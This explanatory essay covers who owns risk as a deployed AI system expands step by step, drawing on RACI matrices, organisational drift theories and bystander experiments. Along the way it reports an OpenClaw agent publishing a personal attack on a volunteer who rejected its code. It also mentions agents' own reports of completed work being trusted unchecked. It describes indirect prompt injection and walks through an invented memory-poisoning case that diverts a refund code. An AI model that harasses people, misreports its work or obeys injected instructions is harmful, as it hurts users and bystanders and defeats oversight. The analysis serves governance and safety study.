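# Who is responsible when a deployed AI system grows step by step

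## How a deployed AI system grows, and how a risk can lose its owner

A deployed AI system is one that people use for real tasks, outside the tests of the team that built it. Most change a good deal after release. A year later, a chatbot that began by answering questions may have access to customers' accounts, a memory of earlier conversations and permission to spend money. It may also run on a different model from the one its makers first tested. Each of these changes is a scope expansion, a step that gives a deployed system more users, tasks, data, tools, permissions or autonomy than its earlier approval covered. Somebody usually approves each step. The question is whether a series of sound approvals can add up to a system that nobody has approved as a whole and, if so, who should be responsible for it.

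### The usual steps

Companies differ in the order they follow, but these steps are common.

| Step | What grows | Teams that usually touch it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Employees try the system on their own work | Model training, product, security |
| Limited release | A small group of outside users | Product, safety, legal |
| Wider rollout | Users, countries, volume of requests | Product, platform, legal |
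| New tools and permissions | Data the system can read, actions it can take | Platform, security, vendor |
| New user groups | People with other needs, under other laws | Product, safety, legal, customer |
| Model replacement | Possibly every behaviour at once | Model training or vendor, safety, platform |

The platform team runs the shared accounts, permissions and servers. A vendor is an outside supplier of a model or tool. The customer is the organisation that buys the system and sets it up for its staff or the public it serves.

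OpenAI's Dots, personal agents that keep working between chats, went through several of these steps between September and December 2026. On personal accounts, they were at first a feature of the Pro plan. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports a November test with selected subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan and a worldwide Plus release on 2 December, with the agents due to get email addresses later. The agents' permissions also grew. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that they can now sign in to websites with stored passwords and that Plus users in the US can approve purchases. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the same release covered the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, and Dots are on by default for Enterprise customers. Ortiz names Samir Ahmed as the leader of the work,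 so this is an example of growth, not evidence of a missing owner.

A single release can include several steps. On 18 December 2025, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*, the company made its browser extension, which lets the Claude model read and click on web pages, available on every paid plan. The same release let users start browser tasks from a separate desktop program and teach Claude a workflow by recording it. Sometimes the customer decides whether to turn on a feature. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, an account owner at an Enterprise customer has to enable the version that runs through the company's Cowork agent.

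Replacing the model is the hardest step to see. A programmer can compare two versions of ordinary code line by line. A new model may behave differently on every input, as Iyer (2026) points out in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, and cannot be compared with the old one in this way. Suppliers may also update a model without notice. Iyer cites a study that measured changes in the behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023. OpenAI gave no account of what it had updated. The company using the model may never approve such a change, because nobody there made it. An agent that runs for weeks also accumulates stored information that changes what it does.

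### Four things people call responsibility

Suppose a company lets its chatbot issue refunds. Engineers write the code, and a manager answers for the result. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) adopts the political scientist Mark Bovens's idea that accountability is a relation in which one party owes an explanation to a forum, such as an oversight committee or a regulator, that can question and judge that party and perhaps impose a sanction. If nobody ever questions the manager, the manager is accountable in name only.

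A person can be formally responsible for a system but lack the authority to intervene in it, which *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) calls nominal responsibility. For example, the manager responsible for refunds may have no access to the switch that stops the system, or may need a sales director's consent to use it.

Legal liability concerns who must pay or bear a penalty, and it often falls on the company as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that writers often conflate liability with responsibility in general, and so lose sight of answerability and of the duties that come with a role. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, invented a refund policy, and the airline argued that the bot was a separate legal entity. In 2024, as Iyer recounts, a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable. That settled who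 owed the customer money, but a tribunal can decide liability without deciding which employee should have checked the chatbot's statements about refunds.

An unowned risk is a hazard for which no single person or team has the knowledge, the duty and the authority to act. A hazard can therefore be unowned even when many people know about it. An engineer may know about a fault, a manager may have the duty to deal with it, and a director may have the authority to halt the system, but nobody acts if the three never talk.

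### The RACI matrix and the sign-off gate

Project managers commonly assign duties with a RACI matrix, a table that lists, for each task, who is Responsible (does the work), Accountable (owns the outcome and answers for it), Consulted beforehand and Informed afterwards. Its central rule, according to the Project Management Institute's *Stakeholder Management and RACI* (2026), is that every task has exactly one Accountable person, the accountable owner, however many people share the work. If nobody is Accountable, somebody drops the task, and if two people are, they argue about it. The Institute advises that an AI agent may be Responsible for a bounded task but never Accountable. Before the agent starts work, the company should name the human who takes over when it misbehaves, because otherwise everyone assumes that the AI team is handling it.

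A sign-off gate stops a change until a named person or body approves it. Few companies can put every change through the same gate. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes sorting changes into tiers in advance. Rewording a message would be low impact, changing how an agent retrieves its memories would be medium impact, and changing its access to sensitive data or its role in financial workflows would be high impact. The tier determines how large and how long a trial the change needs, how senior the approver must be, and who may reverse the change.

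A gate also depends on the reviewer understanding what they approve. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) define a responsibility vacuum as a case where a decision has taken effect but no one had both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it in the time available. They trace it to the volume of decisions. Suppose a reviewer needs half an hour to understand a change, and so can review sixteen in an eight-hour day. If AI agents submit eighty, the reviewer has six minutes for each and falls back on checking whether the automated tests passed. The records show the same approval whether or not the reviewer understood the change. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding more automated tests makes this worse, because the tests give the reviewer more reasons to skip reading the change itself.

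Romanchuk and Bondar offer no measurements, and they assume from the start that nobody owns the changes as a batch. Their argument therefore applies when people sign off on a high volume of changes one by one. Their remedy drops the assumption by giving the batch or the whole system an owner.

Iyer criticizes the matrix for a different reason, that it fits AI agents badly. A harmful action may implicate the model, whoever wrote its instructions, the owner of a tool it used and the manager who approved it, and "no standard RACI cleanly resolves it". Iyer would assign owners to the boundaries between components as well as to the components themselves, such as where one team's software relies on the output of another team's agent. The supporting scores come from modelled teams and assume that AI teams today lack owners for those boundaries. Iyer supports that assumption with a handful of public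 incidents, but it is much of what is in dispute.

### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called a similar difficulty in government the problem of many hands: when many officials contribute in many ways to a decision, it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible for it. He argued that blaming whoever is at the top distorts the idea of responsibility, and so does blaming everyone together. He preferred to judge each person by two tests, which Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, spells out: whether the person's act or omission helped to cause the outcome, and whether the person acted free of ignorance and compulsion.

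Thompson allows few excuses. He rejects "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" because accepting it for one person means accepting it for all the others, which leaves no one responsible. Ignorance excuses people only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. Executives can be responsible for a mistake they didn't foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. By this test, if bad combinations of changes are a familiar pattern, a manager who approved one change cannot be excused on the grounds that nobody could have predicted how it would combine with four others.

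Even so, he concedes that the faults of individuals often add up to much less than the harm. To prevent future harm, he proposes appointing people to watch the organisation's structure and get its defects corrected, and blaming them if they neglect that job. They need both knowledge and independence, which are hard to combine because the best inside knowledge tends to come from long friendships with colleagues.

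In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) think the puzzle is overstated. They argue that claims that responsibility falls short "in principle" are too hasty and arise mainly from a fault of method. If they are right, the difficulty in a software company is mostly the practical one of tracing who contributed what, and good records would help a lot.

Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues restate her analysis. No single person in a software company makes every development decision, separate groups write separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and hardware may also be at fault. Machine learning involves still more people, because different people may frame the task, choose the data, train the model and monitor it in use, and they often start from a model that another company trained. *Regulating autonomous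 and agentic AI* (2026) adds that a risk may come from the interaction of several suppliers' technologies and stay hidden until the customer starts using the system.

Diffusion of responsibility, a separate idea, describes how people behave: each person does less about a problem when others could also deal with it. *AI and the Diffusion of Responsibility*, a column in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, lists replies its author kept hearing from managers and lawyers asked about AI risk, including "We have a committee" and "IT says it's fine". These are anecdotes, but they show how a sensible arrangement can serve as a reason to stop asking about the risk.

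### An invented example

In this invented example, an online shop puts an AI assistant on its help page and expands it over a year in five approved steps. Its RACI matrix looks like this.

| Step | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Answers questions | Model team | Support manager | Legal | Support staff |
| 2. Reads customer accounts | Platform team | Platform manager | Security | Support staff |
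| 3. Remembers customers | Model team | Personalisation manager | Legal | Platform team |
| 4. Issues refunds as store credit | Payments team | Payments manager | Security | Finance |
| 5. Sends email | Messaging team | Messaging manager | Security | Support staff |

Every row has one Accountable name, and every reviewer does a decent job. Visitors may chat without signing in if they give an order number, and the assistant saves what they say under the customer who placed the order. The personalisation manager accepts this because at step three the worst result of a false note is an awkward greeting. The payments manager requires customers to sign in before any refund, and the credit code appears on their own screen. At step five the assistant starts emailing the codes, and the messaging manager checks that it writes only to the customer, at the customer's preferred address.

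A stranger finds an order number on a discarded parcel, opens a chat and tells the assistant that this customer now prefers a different email address. The assistant stores the note. A month later the real customer signs in and asks for a refund, and the assistant emails a $60 refund code to the stranger. The theft was possible only because the assistant could keep the false address after the first chat ended, issue refunds, and send the code by email instead of showing it on the real customer's screen.

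This is a cumulative effect, a hazard that several changes create together and none creates alone. The table has no row for it, and the rule of one Accountable person cannot expose that gap because it only checks the names within existing rows. Sorting changes into tiers might not have helped either, since the memory feature would probably have gone in the middle tier based on what it could do at the time. This is also not a responsibility vacuum in Romanchuk and Bondar's sense, because each manager had authority over one change and understood it.

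The hazard went live at step five, so the messaging manager had the last chance to catch it before launch. To do so, the manager would have had to review what the whole assistant could now do, but the review covered whether email was safe. The obvious fix is to add a sixth row for the assistant as a whole, with an accountable owner who sees every change and can halt any of them. The Project Management Institute likewise recommends extra rows for governing the agent itself. Such a row gives the owner the duty, and the authority if the company grants it, but not the knowledge, so even a real owner might still have missed the trick with the parcel.

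### Counting the combinations

People worry about this because the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of features. Each of *n* features can pair with *n* − 1 others, and counting each pair once gives *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that may interact. Going from four features to eight raises the number of pairs from 6 to 28, while the number of single-change reviews only doubles, from four to eight. The shop's five features make 10 pairs, and a check of all ten could still have missed the theft, which needs three features at once. There are *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 groups of three, which is 10 for five features and 56 for eight.

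This example illustrates the worry but does not prove it. The formula counts possible interactions, and most of them may be harmless or never happen. Designers can also keep features apart. For example, if refund codes went only to the address on the account, nothing in the assistant's memory could divert them. The total would also be the same if the shop launched all five features at once. Gradual growth is worse only if it leads reviewers to look at one feature at a time. It could even help, because reviewers would have only 4 new pairs to check when the fifth feature is added, instead of all 10 at once.

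### Two rival expectations

Small steps may hide cumulative risk. Each change looks minor beside the last, each approver sees only one part, and practice moves away from the conditions under which someone judged the system safe. Theorists call this organisational drift. If this account is right, we should expect investigators of serious failures to keep finding a series of approved changes whose combined risk nobody owned. We should also expect little benefit from filling in the existing rows of the matrix more carefully.

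Small steps may instead make risk visible and reversible. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz that Dots went to Pro subscribers first because they need a lot of computing power, and because a limited rollout would help the company and its users learn how people use them. A company that has changed one thing for a few users knows what to undo when something breaks. If so, staged rollout should catch most faults while they are easy to fix, and the bad failures should come from big changes or changes that skipped the stages.

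Choosing between the two requires evidence, and the answer may differ by kind of hazard. The shop can switch off email in a minute but cannot recall codes it has already sent. A two-week trial of the email feature might well have ended before any customer with a false address asked for a refund.

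## Theories of organisational drift and their critics

The worry that small, sensible steps can lead a system into danger comes from studies of ferries, space shuttles and military aircraft. Its present form comes mostly from four writers: the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, the sociologist Diane Vaughan, the former military engineer Scott Snook and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker. All four think that disaster can follow from people doing their jobs normally, but they disagree about what causes the drift, and so about who could have stopped it.

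### Rasmussen: pressure towards the boundary

Instructions never settle every detail of a job. The person writing a rule usually has one task in mind, while the person following it is doing several at once. As a result, Rasmussen observed in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), nobody follows rules to the letter in practice. Civil servants can stage a strike simply by obeying every rule. People use the freedom that instructions leave them to try small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of gas molecules.

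Two pressures push everyday variations in how people work in one direction. Managers seek lower costs, which moves work away from the boundary of bankruptcy, and workers look for easier methods, which moves it away from the boundary of overload. Together, these pressures move work towards a third boundary, where it stops being safe.

Hazardous plants usually have several layers of protection, so that one failure does no harm. Rasmussen thinks this design hides drift. If someone weakens one layer, nothing visible happens, because the others hold. How far one person can safely go depends on what other people have done to the other layers, which that person usually cannot see. Eventually an ordinary slip gets through all of them. Preventing that slip would achieve little, he argues, because with the layers in that state a different slip would have set off the accident later.

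One of his examples is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. His diagram of the causes covers ship and harbour design, cargo and passenger handling, scheduling and the crew's work. Truck companies routinely carried excess loads, the ship carried too many passengers, and managers transferred it to Zeebrugge, where docking required a different procedure. Each department was saving time or money on its own work. None of the people making these decisions was in a position to see the whole pattern, although an investigator can reconstruct it afterwards.

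On Rasmussen's account, nobody could see the whole system, and each person's duty covered only their own department. He proposes making the safety boundary visible to the people who work near it and letting them practise working there. He also wants analysts to list everyone whose decisions affect a hazard and check what each knows about the state of the system, because "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel."

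Where the law sets safety goals instead of detailed rules, he expects safety to become part of ordinary management and the separate safety organisation to become obsolete. That would make the managers under the most cost pressure responsible for safety, which is hard to reconcile with his own account of what cost pressure does.

### Vaughan: disaster by the rules

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986 because of a failure in its O-rings, the rubber-like seals in the joints of its booster rockets. A presidential commission found that NASA managers had gone ahead with the launch despite objections from engineers at the contractor, who feared the effect of cold weather on the seals. The accepted account became that managers broke rules and knowingly took a risk to keep to the schedule.

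Vaughan took up the case as an example of organisational misconduct and closely studied the three most controversial rule violations. Vaughan (2004) recounts in *Theorizing disaster* that she discovered in the thirteenth month of her research that NASA's rules had allowed all three. In 1985, for example, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters after severe O-ring damage, and the project manager waived it before every remaining flight. Commission members took "waive" to mean "ignore", but at NASA a waiver was a signed document recording that engineers had done an extra review and found grounds for an exception.

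Her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, reconstructs the decisions about the boosters from 1977 onwards. The same five steps kept recurring:

1. Engineers found unexpected damage after a flight.
2. NASA formally recognised it as a possible danger.
3. Engineers analysed the evidence.
4. NASA formally accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew again.

The first decision to accept damage set a numerical standard for how much was tolerable, and each safe shuttle return made that standard a stronger precedent. Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance. Engineers and managers made these decisions together, and the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had written the earlier risk assessments.

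She attributes it to three causes that worked together. One was the habit of acceptance that built up with each launch. Another, the "culture of production", was the pressure of budgets and schedules, which made compromise an ordinary part of engineering. A booster manager told her he had spent far more time on parachutes than on O-rings, because a booster sank and cost money if its parachute failed, while eroded O-rings had no serious economic consequences.

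Her third cause, "structural secrecy", is the way an organisation's structure can hide how serious a problem is even when everyone has heard of it. NASA reviewed each launch at four levels. At the lowest, engineers argued for a day over thick packets of charts. At the top, they had two pages and ten minutes, and the contradictory data was gone. The pattern of the damage also misled people. As Vaughan explains in *System Effects*, a flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, unusual damage looked unlikely to recur, and frequent damage came to look routine.

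The Challenger disaster suggests that naming an owner is not enough. The boosters had a project manager, the O-ring problem had a formal status, and someone signed for every exception. Several bodies also had a duty to check for risks. But NASA's internal safety staff got their money and authority from the organisation they were checking, and could not run their own tests. An external safety panel was more independent but inspected infrequently. Both learned about the risk from the engineers who had already accepted it, so neither had independent knowledge of it.

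### Snook: practical drift

In April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. According to *Rasmussen and practical drift*, an online guide to these theories, the helicopter pilots had made an operational error and the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft had partly failed. Communication with the controllers aboard an AWACS, a flying radar station, was poor, and the fighter pilots mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones.

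Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) attributes the failure of so many checks on the same morning to practical drift, "the slow steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Planners write rules for the worst case, in which every unit depends closely on the others. On most days the units hardly interact and the rules seem excessive, so each unit trims them to suit its own work, and the trimmed version becomes legitimate through "unremarkable repetition". When the units do have to depend on each other, each acts on its local habits while assuming that the others still follow the written rules.

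This account needs no cost-cutting. Practical people with a quiet few years are sufficient.

Here, unlike at Zeebrugge, somebody was supposed to see the whole situation, because the AWACS crew had the job of watching the aircraft in the area. But several controllers shared that job, and Snook explains their failure to step in partly by diffusion of responsibility. Above them, the Army and the Air Force each ran their own operations, and nobody checked whether one service's habits matched what the other assumed. The same thing can easily happen at a software company, for example when a security team relies on a manual check that the support team has stopped doing.

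### Dekker: drift into failure

Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) goes furthest in arguing that a complex organisation can fail while each part works as its designers intended. In his account, scarce resources drive the drift, which happens in small steps. Early conditions can have large effects later, and nobody fully understands how the organisation's technology behaves. The regulators and safety boards that should stop the drift adapt along with everyone else, and they make it look legitimate by approving each step.

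One of his cases is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific in 2000 after a poorly greased screw mechanism in the tail wore out. Over the preceding years, the airline had lengthened the time between greasings in several steps, with the regulator's approval, and no step looked reckless compared with the one before it. Of the four accounts, this one is closest to the scope expansion of an AI system, because the changes were explicit and someone approved them.

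If everyone's knowledge is local, nobody, including a designated owner, can see the whole system, and a new overseer is one more part that can drift. Dekker puts more hope in outsiders and dissenters who question what insiders take for granted. The greasing intervals suggest a more modest remedy, however. Anyone required to compare the newest interval with the original, as well as with the previous one, would have seen a large change without understanding the whole airline.

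### What drift predicts that error does not

Ordinary human error also causes accidents, so a theory of drift should lead investigators to expect something different in the records.

| Account | Expected from isolated errors | Expected from drift |
|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen | Mistakes go in all directions, and fixing the one that triggered the accident makes the system safer | Several protections have weakened in the direction that saves money or effort, and another trigger would do |
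| Vaughan | Broken rules or hidden information | Signed exceptions, wide agreement, and a standard that loosens after each success |
| Snook | The gap between rules and practice has nothing to do with how long things have been quiet | The gap widens in quiet periods, and the accident comes when units that usually work apart suddenly interact |
| Dekker | Some part or person fell short of the current standard | Everything met the current standard, which had moved a long way from the original |

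A company could look for most of these signs before anything went wrong. Researchers have mostly looked afterwards, and critics have concentrated on that.

### The case against

Investigating a disaster can show that drift preceded it, but not how often drift leads to disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators find drift in 90 of 100 organisations that had a major accident and in 85 of 100 similar organisations that did not. Finding drift in an organisation would then multiply the odds of an accident by only 90/85, or about 1.06. Nobody knows the real figure for organisations without accidents, because few people investigate when nothing has gone wrong.

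Dekker made much the same point in 2004, before his book on drift. In a passage that *Rasmussen and practical drift* quotes, he suggests that departures from procedure may come before safe outcomes as often as before accidents. Another safety researcher, Erik Hollnagel, thinks that variation in everyday work normally produces "a drift to success", as people gradually learn to handle uncertainty. The habits that Snook blames for the shootdown may be the same kind that keep most operations running.

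Vaughan's evidence partly supports this objection. The shuttle had 60,000 components, and more than 700 had the same official severity rating as the boosters. She found the words "acceptable risk" on the charts for other components too. NASA was therefore accepting known flaws throughout the shuttle, and most of those flaws never destroyed a shuttle. The O-ring decisions look like a steady decline partly because readers already know that the O-rings failed.

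Hindsight also affects which evidence people collect, as Vaughan showed in the case of the presidential commission. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference the night before the launch, but the commission called only the seven who had opposed launching to testify. Its report also said that a 1977 memo had called the booster design unacceptable, when the memo had actually called leaving the design unchanged unacceptable. But Vaughan also knew how the launch had ended, which gave her the same good reason as the commission to follow the boosters through the archive.

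Rasmussen's account also has the problem that almost any history fits it. An accident can be explained by saying that the organisation had crossed the safety boundary, and the absence of one by saying that it has not reached the boundary yet or that a safety campaign has pushed it back. Since people can rarely locate the boundary beforehand, neither result counts against the theory. To test it, someone would have to say in advance where the boundary lies and which way practice will move.

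Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who had objected most strongly to the launch, told Vaughan after reading her draft, "You make us sound like puppets." His complaint was moral. If budgets, structure and culture explain every decision, it is hard to see who should answer for any of them. But Vaughan's explanation doesn't have to excuse anyone, because following the rules is no defence against Thompson's charge of negligent ignorance.

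### What the defenders can answer

These objections apply less to Vaughan's study than to most. She worked forward through the decisions in order and checked later testimony against documents written at the time. She also had something close to a comparison group. NASA did stop flights for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine, and the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had earlier started a two-month delay. General recklessness would not explain why the same organisation, with the same schedule, handled obvious dangers well and ambiguous, recurring damage badly.

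Investigators found nearly the same organisational causes again in the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia, as Vaughan's theory would predict. This was not an independent test, because Vaughan joined the investigation's staff and wrote a chapter of its report, as she describes in *NASA Revisited*.

A better reply is to study organisations that rarely fail. Vaughan's *Dead Reckoning* (2021) examines air traffic control, which Vaughan (2024) presents as a negative case, a system that mostly gets it right. From the 1980s, a Berkeley group that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin also studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous operations with few serious accidents. Their cases included aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. They described overlapping checks, constant training and a readiness to let whoever knows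 most take charge in an emergency. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop operations.

If that is right, drift is not inevitable. On the flight deck, many people can also halt the work, while the captain is still accountable for the ship. The RACI matrix tends to combine the authority to halt work with accountability for it.

This research has the opposite selection problem, because it studies organisations chosen for their success and seldom checks whether failed ones had the same habits. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) found a series of close calls in US nuclear weapons operations, which had looked like a great success from outside. Still, a practice found in the successes but missing from the disasters is better supported than one inferred from disasters alone. One such practice is letting people stop the work based on what they have seen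 themselves. NASA's safety staff had little chance to do that with the O-rings, because their information came from the project.

### Rehberger: it worked last time

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an essay applying Vaughan's idea to companies that build on language models. Willison (2025) quotes and endorses it in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger argues that models do not follow instructions reliably, especially when an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads (indirect prompt injection). Companies nevertheless let model output trigger actions with real consequences. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they relax or drop human checks, mistaking the absence of a successful attack for evidence of security.

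He is right that such evidence is weak. Before the Challenger disaster, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. Even if each launch had carried a 12 per cent chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would have happened about one time in twenty, because 0.88 to the 24th power is roughly 0.05. A safe record can be even weaker evidence for an AI agent. An agent may handle ten thousand emails safely, but if only five contained an attack, the company has tested its defences only five times. Attackers also have more reason to try once the agent can spend money, so a safe record from a narrow deployment is poor evidence about a wider one.

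The comparison with NASA is inexact because its engineers could measure the erosion after a flight, whereas a model that would follow instructions in a malicious email shows no sign of this weakness if no such email arrives. A company has to attack its own system to get a comparable measurement.

Popular versions of Vaughan's idea also tend to omit her main finding, that people were following the safety protocols. Willison glosses deviance as ignoring safety protocols or otherwise relaxing standards, and Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes departures from safety protocols that become ingrained. If teams skip a required check, their managers should enforce it, but enforcement changes nothing when teams carry out the check and approve slightly more each time. In that case, someone needs the authority to reset the standard. In his essay, Rehberger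 describes a trend he has observed but does not measure how many companies have either problem.

### "The Responsibility Vacuum": approval under load

The older theories describe changes that take years, whereas the responsibility vacuum that Romanchuk and Bondar describe can develop in an afternoon. Their formal argument uses two rates. *G* is the number of decisions needing approval that agents generate in a given time, and *H* is the number a person can properly understand in that time.

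- While *G* is no greater than *H*, the reviewer can understand each decision and answer for it.
- Once *G* exceeds *H* multiplied by some threshold *τ*, each decision gets less time than understanding requires. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that review then stops working as a check altogether, and does not just get somewhat worse.
- A company can add agents much faster than it can add human attention, so *G* can always grow past *τH*. Better tools or training raise the threshold but never remove it.

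The claim applies only under five conditions: agents' output can outgrow any fixed human capacity, a person must formally approve each change, nobody is responsible for the batch as a whole, the company rewards speed over careful review, and authority covers each decision separately. It is also limited to decisions that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as payments and software releases.

After a failure, it turns out that nobody in the chain of approval checked the work itself. The reviewer relied on the automated tests. A test may have relied on the agent's own report that its work had passed. The software coordinating the agents checked only that the job had finished in the proper form. In Romanchuk and Bondar's schematic code, this means that the output contains the word "COMPLETE", no tasks remain open and the declaration of completion has held for at least two rounds.

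The argument about rates shows that enough changes would overwhelm any reviewer, but not that companies have reached that volume. The sudden collapse is also doubtful, because a reviewer with eighty changes and time to study only sixteen could choose the riskiest instead of glancing at them all. That would preserve responsibility where it matters most, provided someone can tell beforehand which changes are risky. The shop's memory feature shows how that can go wrong.

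They also argue that extra automated tests make things worse because reviewers get used to reading test results and lose the routine of reading the changes themselves, so *H* falls even if the number of staff stays the same. This is plausible, but tests could also catch the dull mistakes and leave reviewers time for the interesting ones, and only data could settle the question. A company can also reduce the problem by making more actions reversible, since the argument doesn't apply to reversible actions.

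Romanchuk and Bondar see three choices for a company in this position:

- It can slow the agents to a rate that people can check, and give up much of the gain from automation.
- It can make someone responsible for the results of a batch or of the whole system, and accept some risk from individual changes.
- It can let automated systems approve changes and treat the consequences as the organisation's liability. No individual then answers for a particular decision, and the law for such an arrangement barely exists.

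Ownership of the batch is the most attractive of these, but it does not meet their own definition of responsibility. An owner who could not understand eighty changes individually will not understand them as a batch. The role makes sense only if the owner answers for something a person can understand, such as how often changes are faulty and how quickly the company can undo them. Their comparison with high-frequency trading supports this. After automated trading became too fast for people to oversee, regulators introduced circuit breakers, which halt a market without requiring anyone to understand each trade.

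### "No One to Blame": a catalogue of causes

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the conditions under which nobody can be held to account for an AI system, however hard people try. They coded 15 academic papers and 27 interviews collected for a broader project, and sorted the results into 20 themes in nine categories.

| Category | Why nobody answers |
|---|---|
| Actor network dynamics | Many people, teams and companies share the work |
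| Sanction incapacity | The apparent culprit, such as an AI agent, cannot go to jail or pay a fine |
| Regulatory gap | The rules are unclear, or the people building the system do not know them |
| Systemic ambiguity | Nobody can explain an output or trace it to a cause |
| Moral incapacity | An AI system lacks the capacities that moral blame presupposes |
| Temporal rationalization | The system acts or changes faster than oversight can follow |
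| Accountability displacement | People shift the blame to others, or to the AI |
| Ideological rationalization | People describe AI as inevitable or too complex to govern |
| Economic-driven prioritization | Profit and speed come first |

The theme closest to gradual growth is "diachronic erosion", in which accountability weakens over time as developers hand over their work, models drift and updates accumulate. One interviewee wondered whether a developer who set a model's initial parameters is still accountable after the model has learned from new data for six months. Nguyen and colleagues also found eight links in which one category contributes to another. For example, spreading work across many organisations makes outcomes harder to trace, which weakens oversight. They kept a link only if at least three passages in their material described it. The links are therefore evidence of what researchers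 and practitioners believe, and nobody has yet tested them against actual failures.

Nguyen and colleagues applied the framework to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and found 17 of the 20 conditions. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to matplotlib, a popular programming library. The person running the agent remained unidentified for more than a week. Nguyen and colleagues concede that they chose an extreme case. OpenClaw also has hundreds of contributors and a licence that disclaims liability, so it has little in common with a company that can appoint a manager.

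Their most useful conclusion for such a company is that a clear allocation of responsibilities, combined with tracking, may deal with diffusion among teams inside one organisation. This is more hopeful than their title, and they consider such diffusion one of the easier conditions to solve. Most conditions would take new rules or different commercial incentives, and no arrangement could make an AI agent itself answerable, because it cannot experience punishment or remorse. Allocating responsibilities within a company would settle who has the duty to act, but it would not give that person the independent knowledge that NASA's safety staff lacked.

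## Controlled experiments with people and with teams of AI agents

Giving every task one owner is worthwhile only if people act differently when they share a duty than when they hold it alone. Accident histories can't show whether they do, because nobody can rerun the Challenger launch with fewer people in the chain of review, but an experimenter can give the same job to one person and to several and compare the results. Psychologists have done this with emergencies since the 1960s and later with the monitoring of machines, and in 2026 researchers did it with teams of AI agents. These experiments test only one part of the argument, whether splitting a job leaves some of it undone, and none of them follows a system that grows over months.

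### Bystanders in an emergency

In 1964 newspapers reported that 38 people had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York and that none had called the police, an account later researchers have questioned. Commentators at the time took it as proof that city life makes people callous. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, suspected instead that each witness did less because there were other witnesses.

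Darley and Latané recruited 72 students for what looked like a discussion of college life over an intercom. Each student sat alone in a small room. One of the other speakers mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and later he seemed to have one, choking and begging for help. All the other voices were recordings. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not find out what anyone else was doing about the seizure. The researchers varied the number of other people the student believed were listening, and timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the seizure.

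| Other witnesses, as the student believed | Students | Reported before the victim's voice cut out | Average time to report | Chance that at least one witness would report by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column gives the victim's chance of getting help, calculated with their formula 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ, where *P* is one witness's chance of reporting and *n* is the number of witnesses. By that point, five witnesses gave the victim almost exactly the same chance of help as one, but the extra four did cause delay. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone witnesses had reported, while nobody in the largest groups had.

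The students who knew of other witnesses said this had not affected what they did. If people cannot notice this effect in themselves, asking employees whether they leave problems to others is a poor way to find out. Many of the students who stayed put had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. Darley and Latané thought these students were still hesitating and had never decided against helping.

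Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results covering more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by an average of 0.35 of a standard deviation, conventionally between a small and a medium effect. The effect was weaker when the emergency looked dangerous and when the bystanders knew each other.

Footage of real streets is much more encouraging. In *Would I be Helped?* (2019), Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. In 91 per cent of them, at least one bystander stepped in to calm things down or help a victim. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and about four helped. Each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would help by about 10 per cent.

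This does not contradict the seizure experiment, because most of the people on the street still did nothing. The number of people in a crowd can more than offset each person's reluctance to help. Some of the helpers may have been friends of the people fighting, since Philpot and colleagues counted everyone but the two main parties as a bystander. A later review, *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, cites camera studies in which social ties made intervention more likely and bystanders calmed fights by coordinating.

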